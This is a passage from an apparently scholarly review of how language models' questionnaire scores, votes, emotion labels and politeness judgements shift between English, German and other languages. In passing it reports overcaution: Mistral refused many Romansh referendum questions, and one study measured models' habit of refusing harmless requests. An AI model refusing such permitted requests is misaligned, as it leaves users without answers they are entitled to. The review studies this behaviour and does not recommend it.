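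The gaps also cast doubt on comparisons between studies in different languages. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in published Russian versions. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism in the Eysenck inventory, whereas Shao and colleagues found high emotional stability in most of theirs. This difference can't be attributed to language, because the two groups used different questionnaires and mostly different models. Fedorinina and colleagues also put a whole questionnaire into one prompt, while Shao and colleagues asked each item separately. Identifying a language effect would require an English run of the same test, which Fedorinina and colleagues plan to do next.

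The study found that, in Russian, scores on personality questionnaires such as the BFI-2 (a 60-item Big Five test) hardly changed across repeated runs and different randomness settings, but anxiety and depression scores varied a lot. Part of that contrast comes from the measure of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the average. A depression score that moves between 0 and 2 out of 100 looks very unstable by this measure, though the model denies being depressed every time. A Big Five test should still give more reliable results than a symptom checklist when comparing German with English.

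### Swiss referendums in four languages

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. For each, a model received the official summary in German, French, Italian or Romansh, with instructions in the same language, and had to answer yes or no. The study tests attitudes rather than personality, but unlike most of these studies, it uses long texts that a government published in several languages for its own citizens. Poor machine translation therefore can't explain the differences between languages.

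| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
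| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one of the 48 votes, and Mistral on half of them. For every model, the German and French results differ by at most 11 percentage points. The most extreme results are Llama's in Italian and Mistral's in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Mistral refused to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so its 82 percent "yes" share is based on about 28 votes. If we count the refusals as "no", the share falls to about 48 percent, still far above the 17 percent in German.

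The consistency figures need to be corrected for chance agreement. Grok votes no on nearly everything, and a model that voted at random with Grok's yes rates would give the same answer in all four languages on about 61 percent of the votes, so Grok's 83.3 percent is less impressive than it looks. With GPT-5.4's yes rates, chance agreement is only about 13 percent.

However, GPT-5.4 may have partly relied on memorised referendum results. Its votes in German matched the actual results 97.9 percent of the time. A model that has memorised how the Swiss voted will give the same answer in every language, whatever its attitudes are. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these, and the test covered only models with known release dates.

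Barmettler compared the gaps between models' answers to German and French prompts with the gaps between how German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss cantons actually voted, and found no significant relationship (the correlation was −0.231). With 48 votes, the test could easily have missed a weak one. For now, the differences between answers look more like uneven handling of the languages than like imitation of their speakers.

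### What size of shift matters?

To interpret a shift between languages, we need to know how much the scores move when the language stays the same. In the Swiss study, the models gave the same answer on 81 to 96 percent of the votes whether they received a short summary, a longer one or the full booklet. Mistral and Llama changed their answers much more often between languages than any model did between these booklet versions. GPT-5.4 changed only one answer between languages, which is no more than we would expect from rewriting the question.

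*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison for personality questionnaires, because it measured how much models' answers vary within one language. For their test, PERSIST, the researchers gave open models of many sizes a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a test of darker traits. They shuffled the items into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, with the models' randomness turned off. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to an individual item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. In the largest models, paraphrasing increased the variation beyond what shuffling caused. Letting a model reason before it answered mostly increased the variation too.

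We can use this figure to roughly check the German optimism result. If each of six items varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √6 ≈ 0.12, and the difference between two such averages has one of 0.12 × √2 ≈ 0.17. The German drop of 0.29 is about 1.7 times that, so a single model could occasionally produce a drop this large by chance. Xie and colleagues averaged six models, which should make such chance drops rarer. But averaging doesn't remove effects of the German wording, because all six models were given the same translation.

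This calculation uses a number from other questionnaires and other models, and 0.3 is a lower bound. It is good enough to show that a 20 percent shift on a short scale deserves confidence, while a 5 percent shift deserves little. A much better test would be to write several versions in German and several in English, then check whether scores differ more between the languages than between versions in the same language.

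Telling a model which country it comes from can change its scores more than translating the questionnaire. When Amidei and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer the English Eysenck questionnaire as a native speaker from a particular country, its extraversion score rose from 3.05 to between 4.75 (United Kingdom) and 5.97 (Australia), out of 6. No translated version produced a score near the Australian figure. If a test's German instructions describe the respondent even slightly differently from the English ones, that difference may affect the scores more than the language of the items does.

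### Bilingual people change too

Xie and colleagues treat any language shift in a model as a departure from human behaviour. They assume that people who speak several languages typically get consistent results on the same questionnaire in each of them. Amidei and colleagues review three studies of bilinguals that found otherwise:

- Spanish-English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness when they answered in English, and lower on neuroticism.
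- Chinese-English bilingual students scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and openness when answering as native speakers of English, and higher on neuroticism and conscientiousness as native speakers of Chinese.
- Swedish-English bilingual students scored higher on extraversion in English.

One explanation is that a language reminds people of the culture in which they use it, and this partly shapes how they see themselves. The first study supports this, since it found similar differences between people in Mexico and the United States who each answered in their own language. The Chinese-English study is less comparable to a change of language alone, because the students had to imagine being native speakers, much as GPT-4o was told to answer as an Australian.

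A score shift between English and German doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong, or that a model is like or unlike a person. GPT-4o scored higher on extraversion in the published Spanish version than in English, whereas the Spanish-English bilinguals were more extraverted in English. The human results that Amidei and colleagues summarise give only the direction of each shift, so we can't say whether models shift more than people do. A useful human baseline for German would be German-English bilinguals who complete the same two versions as the model.

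### Do human questionnaires measure personality in models at all?

The comparisons so far assume that English scores measure a model's personality, which many researchers doubt. If a questionnaire doesn't measure a model's agreeableness in English, a lower score in German can't show that the model is less agreeable in German.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. They measured this by reversing the scores on negatively worded items and subtracting their average from the average for positively worded items. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. More than a million people who had taken the same 50-item test online averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored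 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is within the human range but higher than 89 percent of people.

The tendency to agree with items, whichever way they are worded, persisted in the next generation of models. In the English rating-scale test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's averages for positive and reversed items of the same trait were about 1.9 points apart on a seven-point scale. If this tendency is weaker in German, the difference will lower the German score on any scale with mostly positive items.

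A deeper objection is that the five traits may not apply to models. Psychologists speak of five factors because people's answers to certain groups of items tend to go together. People who agree that they are talkative also tend to agree that they like company, but this tells us little about whether they keep their desk tidy. Sühr and colleagues had models complete the BFI-2 in the role of 100 different characters and looked for the same pattern. None of the models produced five clean groups of items. GPT-4 came closest, partly separating positive items from negative ones.

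Those models are old, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in total scores, and four of the five traits had correlations of at least 0.92, so they effectively formed a single trait. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it moved scores towards socially desirable traits.

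If agreeableness and conscientiousness are nearly the same thing in models, a shift in agreeableness under German prompts is probably a shift in how favourably the model describes itself, which is less interesting than a change of character. The habit of sounding like a good assistant may carry over only partly from English to German. No one has tested this for German, but it is a better first guess than the idea that the model has absorbed a German temperament.

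Rewriting the items for models solves part of the problem. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human items failed as descriptions of language models, while adapted ones could pass. But Tosato and colleagues replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects" and found that the adapted items were just as unstable as the originals when reordered.

### Two replies

Shao and colleagues accept that models have no human personality and propose to read the scores as response tendencies. A lower German optimism score then means only that the model tends to choose lower answers on these items in German. The tendency can still be real and reproducible, since their classifier recognised models from their answers even across languages. The classifier can use small, reliable differences on 157 separate items, many of which disappear in a total score, as well as which items a model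 leaves unanswered. Its success therefore need not conflict with the 3 percent that Zierahn and colleagues attribute to differences between models.

Reading the scores only as a response tendency describes them more accurately but makes them less useful. A company that wants a friendly German assistant cares how the model writes to customers rather than how it fills in questionnaires, so the scores help only if this tendency predicts that behaviour.

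Earlier studies had found that models' questionnaire answers often don't match their behaviour, but those studies used questionnaires written for humans, so the mismatch could have come from the items. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* with a new questionnaire about things models do, such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests or giving in to the user. In English, 25 models answered 300 items 30 times each, and the answers formed five stable factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Contreras then collected 2,500 free answers from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of these answers on the same five qualities.

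The correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings averaged 0.09. For guardedness it was slightly negative, even though the raters agreed more on this quality than on any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Tosato and colleagues cite other work in which self-reports did match behaviour, so whether they generally do is still unsettled. Contreras didn't borrow human concepts, so such borrowing can't explain the mismatch.

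The strongest reason not to infer much from a questionnaire shift between English and German is that a model's answers may not match how it writes. Its warmth score may drop in German while its writing stays just as warm, or its writing may become colder with no change in the score.

Researchers can avoid self-reports by having a judge model infer the traits from conversations. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with English and Japanese dialogues and found that Big Five scores generally differed little between the languages, though they differed more in a few combinations of personality, role and style. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both languages, so the comparison depends on whether it applies the same standard in each. Judge models' ratings can also match a model's self-reports more closely than people's ratings do. In the study by Contreras,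 models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings, but only at 0.18 with people's.

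## Sentiment and emotion labels compared with human annotators

Unlike questionnaires, texts that people have labelled come with answers to compare a model's against. If several German speakers found the writer of a Reddit post angry, researchers can check whether a model agrees, and whether it still agrees when the instructions are in German instead of English.

The basic experiment keeps the text and its human label fixed and varies the language of the instruction. For example, a researcher gives a model the sentence "Seit drei Wochen warte ich auf eine Antwort" (I've been waiting three weeks for an answer) twice, once after "Does this text express anger?" and once after "Drückt dieser Text Wut aus?" A bad translation of the text or a change of annotators therefore can't explain a difference between the answers. But the researcher still has to translate the instruction, and "Wut" is closer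 to rage than "anger" is, so a model that answers yes in English and no in German may be answering slightly different questions.

### Early results

In *GPT Is an Effective Tool for Multilingual Psychological Text Analysis* (PNAS, 2024), Rathje, Mirea and colleagues compared several versions of GPT with human annotators on 47,925 tweets and news headlines in 12 languages, not including German. The models' ratings of sentiment, emotions and similar qualities correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English word lists. Newer versions did better, especially in less widely spoken languages.

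*English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification* (Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes, 2024) compared English prompts with machine-translated ones on texts in 18 languages. The six models tested were small classifiers trained in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. To label "I won the lottery", such a classifier estimates how likely "This text expresses joy", "This text expresses anger" and similar statements are to follow from it, then chooses the emotion in the most likely statement.

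On Facebook posts, English prompts scored on average 2.5 macro-F1 points higher than German ones, on a 100-point scale. On German descriptions of emotional events, the lead was only 1.3 points, and two of the six classifiers did better with German prompts. All six scored rather low by today's standards. The best averaged 36 on the German texts with English prompts and 32 with German ones.

With a gap this small, the choice of a single German word could matter. Bareiß and colleagues checked a sample of the translations and found them good, but their German prompt for sadness was "Dieser Text drückt Trauer aus", and "Trauer" is closer to grief than the everyday word, "Traurigkeit". In one of their examples, the writer is standing at a grave, and the classifier correctly chose "Trauer" with the German prompt but shame with the English one. In another, about the end of a holiday, it chose sadness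 with the English prompt but joy with the German one. These results would fit a German label with a narrower meaning, but the same classifier also chose "Trauer" for a bad cold.

### BRIGHTER: 28 languages

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers of each language marked which emotions the writer seemed to feel (anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy or surprise) and how intense each one was, from 0 to 3. A text can have several emotions or none. The German texts come from Reddit forums, including ones about relationships, pregnancy and depression, and seven people labelled each text. The English texts include personal stories from Reddit, and between 5 and 30 people labelled each text.

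An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average intensity is above 0.5. If two of seven annotators perceive moderate anger (intensity 2) and the other five perceive none, anger counts as present, because the average is (2 + 2) / 7 ≈ 0.57. A model that agrees with the majority that such a text shows no anger loses points.

Five models labelled the texts after seeing eight solved examples. In a separate test, the models estimated the intensity of each emotion, and the researchers measured how closely these estimates correlated with the human values.

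| Model | Emotions, English (F1) | Emotions, German (F1) | Intensity, English (r × 100) | Intensity, German (r × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.6 | 57.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.1 | 51.2 | 55.3 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 57.0 | 54.3 | 48.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.7 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 43.3 |
| Dolly-v2-12B | 42.6 | 26.9 | 13.4 | 7.4 |

Four of the five models labelled emotions better in English than in German. Llama and DeepSeek were among those four, but they rated emotion intensity better in German. Qwen did better in German on labels and in English on intensity. These mixed results make it hard to conclude that a particular model is worse at German emotions. The English and German scores also come from different texts and different annotators, so they don't isolate the effect of language.

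Comparing prompt languages gives clearer evidence, because the texts and labels stay the same. The models tended to do better with English prompts than with prompts in the language of the text. The exception was Algerian Arabic, on which Qwen did better when prompted in Modern Standard Arabic. English prompts helped most for languages with little training data, such as Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa (a language of Mozambique), where Llama and Dolly did poorly with prompts in the language of the text. Models are trained on far more German than Emakhuwa, so the advantage of English prompts is probably smaller for German.

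Muhammad and colleagues also tried three English wordings of the same question on the English texts. Llama scored 62.1, 66.3 and 63.2, and Mixtral 61.2, 59.4 and 64.6, so rewording a prompt within English can move the score by four or five points. Translating a prompt also rewords it, so if a German version scores three points lower than an English one, another German wording might well close the gap. By comparison, the 1.3-point gap between English and German prompts in the 2024 study is negligible, though its scores were averaged over seven phrasings.

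### When annotators disagree about the same scenario

The usual argument for German prompts is that they make the model interpret text as a German speaker would. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, tested this idea on a task where changing the prompt language should help most. They collected short everyday scenarios and had GPT-4.5 translate them from English into six languages, not including German. Native speakers of each language then chose which of 14 emotions the person in the scenario would feel, with at least five people labelling each scenario.

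The annotators' answers differed considerably between languages. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text scenarios, and English speakers for 166. Swahili speakers chose happiness for 212, and English speakers for 91. Dai and colleagues had selected scenarios where they expected disagreement, keeping only those for which three language models answered differently in different languages. Ordinary product reviews would show much smaller differences.

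The two models tested, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-VL-8B, consistently did better with English instructions, and matching the instruction language to the text language brought no reliable gain. On Japanese scenarios accompanied by an image, Gemma agreed with the Japanese annotators 30.5 percent of the time when instructed in Japanese and 44.1 percent when instructed in English. These results don't fit the idea that the prompt language evokes a culture, because Japanese instructions should then have brought the models closer to the Japanese annotators.

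Models may follow English instructions better because they have seen more of them, but this doesn't easily explain why Gemma also reached 39.3 percent on the Japanese scenarios with Arabic instructions, since it probably doesn't understand Arabic instructions better than Japanese ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the language of the instructions to that of the scenarios may bring out stereotypes. The wording of the Japanese prompt could also be responsible, and a second Japanese wording would have helped test this.

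### Where native-language prompts did better

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *CulturALL*, for which they wrote 2,610 difficult questions about daily life in 51 regions, in 14 languages (again without German). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.5 percent correctly in the original languages and 36.4 percent in English translation.

An eight-point advantage is substantial, but Lin and colleagues translated the whole question, not just the instruction, which removes information. Their questions deliberately avoid naming the culture they are about, so a model has to infer it from the vocabulary and other clues. Someone who asks in Chinese which flowers to give at a festival in late August probably means a Chinese festival, whereas the same question in English could come from anywhere. The search engine may also find better pages for a Chinese query. This is a good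 reason not to translate a German user's question into English before answering it. It is little evidence about whether the instruction "Label the sentiment of this text" should be in German, since the text itself would stay in German either way.

The most striking result in favour of German comes from *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling, 2025), in which Llama-3-8B, a small open model, sorted German texts into the six levels of the European framework for language learners, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). The test set had 25 texts per level. Like sentiment labelling, this task requires the model to match human judgements on a scale with fuzzy boundaries.

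| Prompt | Exactly right | Right or one level off |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.3% | 64.6% |
| German | 33.3% | 75.3% |
| German with six examples | 59.3% | 94.0% |

Ahlers and colleagues attribute the first improvement to matching the prompt's language to the text's, but they also changed the wording. In English, they asked the model to "classify the language level of a given text". In German, they asked it to assess the writer's language skills ("Sprachkenntnisse"), mentioned that the text is German, and forbade any justification. Each of these changes could have helped in English too. Mentioning that the text is German might matter most, because the English prompt doesn't specify the kind of text.

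The ten-point gain came from the A1 and A2 texts. With the English prompt, the model recognised 3 of the 25 A1 texts and none of the A2 texts, and put nearly all the rest in B1. With the German prompt, it recognised 12 A1 texts and 11 A2 texts. (The paper's error matrix for the German prompt is missing 14 texts, but the scores for each level add up to the reported 33.3 percent.) The German prompt did slightly worse on B1 and B2 texts, and the model never answered C1 or C2 with either prompt. The German prompt therefore seems to have moved the boundary between beginners and intermediate learners, which doesn't show that the model understood German better overall. Also, Claude wrote about two thirds of the A1 texts in the full collection because there weren't enough real ones.

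What changed along with the language differs from study to study:

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareiß and colleagues | text, human label | prompt, by machine translation | English, slightly |
| Muhammad and colleagues | text, human label | prompt | mostly English |
| Dai and colleagues | scenario, native speakers' label | instruction | English |
| Lin and colleagues | correct answer | the entire question | original language |
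| Ahlers and colleagues | text, human grade | language and wording of the prompt | German |

Native-language prompts did better only where more than the instruction language changed. The sensible default for labelling German reviews is therefore to leave the reviews in German and write the instructions in English. The expected benefit is small, though, and most of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, for which the instruction language may no longer matter.

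### What the solved examples teach

The German prompt did far better with examples than without. With one sample text per level, the model correctly labelled 22 of the 25 C2 texts, up from none, and 21 of the B2 texts, up from 4, but it got slightly worse on A2 and B1. Even without examples it had always answered with a level, so it was evidently attempting the right task. The examples showed where the levels begin and end, and in particular that the top ones were meant to be used. English instructions with the same German examples might have done just as well, but Ahlers and colleagues didn't try that.

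In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the examples while keeping the instructions and labels in English. They gave Qwen3-8B, another small open model, five solved examples from the emotion texts described above. The table also gives Muhammad and colleagues' figures for the share of texts in that collection with two or more emotions.

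| Language of the examples | Texts with two or more emotions | Score on German texts | Score on English texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34% | 64.1 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 39% | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 24% | 45.3 | 52.9 |
| English | 47% | 45.2 | 66.6 |
| Russian | 11% | 44.9 | 51.8 |

The model scores 19 points lower on German texts when its examples are in English instead of German, a much larger difference than any effect of the instruction language in these studies. But the examples evidently don't have to be in the same language as the texts. German examples worked fairly well on English texts, and on Russian texts the model scored higher with Spanish examples (77.4) than with Russian ones (73.9).

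The examples may instead have taught the model how many emotions to assign. In the German test set, 32 percent of the texts have two or more emotions. The closer the share in the examples' source was to 32 percent, the better the model did on German, and the pattern for English texts is nearly the same. On average, two to three of five English examples have more than one emotion, whereas often none of five Russian examples do. A model that has just seen five texts with one emotion each will probably assign only one. The pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only five languages, and Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why English and Russian examples failed equally badly on German.

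The list of labels may also have contributed. The English texts have no disgust labels, because disgust was too rare in them, and the sample German prompt in the paper leaves disgust out of the options. With English examples, the model then has no indication that the label exists. If it never uses disgust, its F1 for that class is zero. Macro-F1 averages over six emotions, so a model that averages 64 on the other five scores 53 overall. This can't be the main reason, because Chinese and Russian examples can include disgust and were no more helpful.

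All these examples were original texts from each language, so the language, the subject matter and the annotators' habits changed together. Translating the German examples into English while keeping their German labels would separate the effect of the language from the other two. If the translated examples worked as well as the originals, that would suggest they helped because of the labelling habits rather than the German. Translating an English prompt's examples into German would keep the English labelling habits, and the numbers above suggest that the habits are what matters. It would be safer to have German speakers label a few original German texts.

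There is some evidence on translated and mixed-language examples, but it comes from writing tasks rather than labelling. In *LUXINSTRUCT*, Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) showed models up to eight examples, each pairing an instruction with a good answer. The answers were always in Luxembourgish, a close relative of German, while the instructions were in English, German, French, Luxembourgish or a mixture. Three judge models then rated the Luxembourgish texts that the tested models wrote for 50 new instructions.

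Gemma 3 27B, the larger of two models, scored 67.1 for fluency without examples. With eight examples, it scored 79.9 when the examples' instructions were in English, 78.4 in German, 78.0 in a mixture and 76.4 in Luxembourgish. Having examples therefore mattered much more than the language of their instructions, presumably because the model learned from the Luxembourgish answers. English scored highest, but a model had translated the instructions from English into the other languages, so any awkwardness in the translations would count against German and Luxembourgish.

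### Carrying the emotion task into German without examples

If examples teach a model both the task and the labelling habits, it should be possible to separate the two inside the model. Xue and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to do this. They extracted a "function vector", a list of numbers that represents the task "name the emotions in this text", and transferred it between English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

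A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier words and pass it on. The procedure finds the heads that carry information about the task and copies what they do:

1. The researchers write prompts with solved examples for a simple task, unrelated to emotion, and record the average activity of each head just before the model answers.
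2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model can no longer tell what the task is. Then they replace the activity of one head with its recorded average and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. They repeat this for every head and keep the most helpful ones, 20 in the case of Qwen3-8B.
3. They give the model emotion prompts with five solved examples in one language, say English, and average the activity of those 20 heads. The sum of the averages is the English function vector for emotion labelling.
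4. The model now gets a German text without any examples. While it processes the text, the researchers add the English vector to its internal state, and then they compare its answer with the German annotators' labels.

Qwen3-8B scored 16.9 on the German texts without a vector, 44.1 with the vector from English examples, and 41.9 with the one from German examples. Vectors from the other three languages gave scores between 41.3 and 43.0. In a harder version, the prompt had no instructions and listed colours and countries next to the emotions. The score without a vector was 0.5, and the English vector raised it to 38.2. With ordinary instructions, the English vector improved Llama-3.1-8B's score less, from 18.9 to 29.1.

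So a German vector has no advantage on German texts, although German examples had a very large one. The vector seems to encode what the task has in common across languages. In one example from the version with colours and countries, the model answered "yellow" to a sentence expressing fear without the vector, and "fear" with it. Much of the gain in that version probably comes from getting the model to name an emotion at all.

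The German score of 44 with a vector is also well below the 64 with German examples, but part of that difference comes from how much of the model's answer was used. Without examples, the researchers read only the first token, so the model could hardly name two emotions. With examples, it could write up to ten tokens.

Xue and colleagues also compared the vectors directly. Qwen3-8B's vectors had similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 across languages, where 1 means the same direction. They take this as a sign that the model represents the task independently of language. The results fit that interpretation, but some of the similarity comes from the experiment's design. The instructions and emotion names were in English in every condition, and the researchers recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, where the words were identical. Vectors from fully German prompts, with "Wut" and "Freude" as labels,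 would be a stricter test.

Adding a vector to the examples had mixed effects. With English examples, it raised the score on German texts from 45.2 to 59.1, which suggests that the model already had an ability to label them that the English examples alone hadn't brought out. But with Chinese or Russian examples, adding the corresponding vector lowered the German score by one or two points. The paper calls the gains consistent, which is too generous.

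### Accuracy and score levels

All these studies measure agreement with human labels, but comparing German customers with English ones also requires the model to make the same kinds of mistakes in both languages. Suppose a model labels 100 English and 100 German reviews, and human annotators labelled half of each set negative and half neutral. In English the model mistakes 20 neutral reviews for negative ones, and in German it mistakes 20 negative reviews for neutral ones. It is 80 percent accurate in both languages, yet it reports 70 negative reviews in English and 30 in German. A company would wrongly conclude that its German customers are much happier. Studies should therefore also report how often the model and the annotators used each label.

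Models probably score lower on the German set because it is harder, not necessarily because they are worse at German. Muhammad and colleagues trained five small classifiers separately on each language, with about 2,600 German and 2,800 English texts, and all five scored 7 to 15 points lower on German. A much stronger system from a 2025 competition, which combined several large models trained for the task, scored 82.3 on English and 73.9 on German, but 88.2 on Russian. A general bias towards English can't explain that order. The German set has six emotions to recognise, while the English set has five, and 27 percent of the German test texts have no emotion, compared with 10 percent of the English ones.

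Human annotators may also agree less in one language than in another, which limits how well any model can do. Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers per language label 100 of the text scenarios. Agreement, measured as an average F1, was 0.81 in both English and Swahili but 0.65 in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the annotators on 57.5 percent of the English scenarios, 51.3 percent of the Hindi ones and 46.5 percent of the Swahili ones. Disagreement among people could explain the model's lower score in Hindi, but not in Swahili, where people agreed as much as they did in English.

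The same check is possible for German, since Muhammad and colleagues published each annotator's labels. Researchers could score each of the seven German annotators against the combined labels of the other six, then do the same with groups of seven who labelled English text. Llama-3.3-70B scored almost nine points lower on German emotions than on English ones. If people's scores drop by about as much, the model's lower score is no reason to think it understands German less well.

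## Politeness and social judgements compared with native speakers

The sentiment of a review depends mostly on what the writer says about the product, while the politeness of a request also depends on who is asking whom and what people in that place expect of each other. *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) quotes a Mandarin invitation that translates literally as "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" The invitation is generous in Mandarin, but a typical American may find it rude. A judge model that labels the translation rude would therefore misjudge the original invitation, even though the label fits the English sentence.

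Linguists explain such cases with the concept of face, the public image that people want others to respect. A request threatens the other person's face a little because it limits their freedom, so speakers soften it with an indirect question, an apology or a reason. Communities differ in how much softening a situation needs. In the Mandarin invitation, the pressure shows the guests that they are welcome.

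In one study, native speakers rated 5,300 American tweets and 5,300 Chinese posts for politeness. Expressions of gratitude correlated more strongly with higher ratings in Chinese than in English, and informal language correlated with lower ratings. The posts differed in topic as well as language, so these correlations don't prove that the same sentence would get different ratings in each language. But they suggest that a list of polite words from one language won't work equally well in another.

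### Requests in nine languages

Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDIP*, tested how far an English standard of politeness applies to other languages. They collected requests that Wikipedia editors wrote to each other in Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. Each request had two sentences, the second a question. Three native speakers rated each of 500 requests per language from −3 (very impolite) to 3 (very polite). The researchers averaged the ratings and kept only the most polite and least polite quarters, which left 250 fairly clear cases per language.

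They then trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on 1,926 English requests and had it classify other requests as polite or impolite. It classified 89.2 percent of English test requests correctly and averaged 80.8 percent in the nine other languages, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was highest in Hindi, at 86.8 percent, and lowest in Russian, at 66.8 percent. GPT-3, which had no such training, reached 80.8 percent in English and averaged 70.6 percent in the other languages.

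Much of what makes an English request polite also makes requests polite in other languages, at least among Wikipedia editors. But the way the researchers recruited annotators may make the transfer look better than it is. Applicants had to rate requests that a classifier trained on English had labelled with high confidence, and the researchers rejected applicants whose ratings differed too much from its predictions. Speakers of four of the languages had checked some of these predictions and found them mostly correct, but the filter could still have excluded people who judge politeness by a distinctly local standard.

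The classifier also did worse than people. When Srinivasan and Choi compared one annotator with the average of the other two, the two matched about 90 percent of the time. The classifier scored at least ten percentage points lower in six of the nine languages.

The annotators were bilingual and also rated some English requests. In eight of the nine languages, they agreed with each other more about requests in their own language than about English ones. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.46 in their own language and 0.36 in English. The two sets of requests were different, but the result is still a reason to be careful with bilingual raters. A German who speaks excellent English may judge politeness less reliably in English than in German.

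The nine languages do not include German. Afrikaans, the closest to German of the nine, had a good result (85.6 percent), but we can't infer from it what German speakers expect of a request. Native speakers could fill this gap by rating the German requests that Ackermann collected. The human ratings of German messages from Pielage and colleagues can't fill it, because they cover dominance and friendliness, and a refusal can be polite without being friendly.

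### Why formality is a poor substitute

Formality was a poor substitute for politeness in Srinivasan and Choi's tests, although German often marks it openly with "du" or "Sie". When their politeness classifier sorted English, French, Italian and Portuguese sentences into formal and informal, it was right on only 73 to 74 percent, even after they adjusted its cut-off. Always choosing the more common label would have been right on 80 percent. A classifier trained on formality recognised politeness with only 53 to 64 percent accuracy across the nine languages, where guessing gives 50.

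Formality still has some effect when the content stays the same. The researchers used pairs in which people had rewritten an informal sentence more formally. In 68 percent of the English pairs, the classifier gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite, and the figures for the other three languages were slightly higher. But both versions got the same label in about four out of five pairs. "Hey, I'm in NYC I'll help you out if your around!" was labelled polite with or without the "Hey", because it is an offer of help. These labels came from the classifier, so they show what it had learned from English ratings, not how people would rate the pairs.

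In German, "Haben Sie das immer noch nicht verstanden?" (Have you still not understood that?) is formal and rude, while "Magst du mir kurz helfen? Das wäre total lieb" (Would you give me a quick hand? That would be so kind) is informal and polite. A test that measures a model's politeness only by how often it uses "Sie" would misjudge both examples.

### Persian taarof

Politeness sometimes involves saying things people don't mean. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," but still expect them to insist on paying. A passenger who says thank you and leaves has made a mistake. This custom of ritual offers and refusals is called taarof. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) used it to test whether language models follow a local rule of politeness.

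The test has 450 scenarios, some written by people and others written by GPT-4 as variants of those. Five native speakers reviewed them all. Each scenario gives the place, the two people's roles, some background and a first line for the model to answer, such as a boss offering an employee coffee. In 70 percent of the scenarios, a good reply uses taarof, for example by declining the coffee at first. In the other 30 percent, taarof would be out of place, so a model that always declined would fail some of them. Refusing a traditional drink that a colleague has brought for everyone, for instance, would seem disrespectful.

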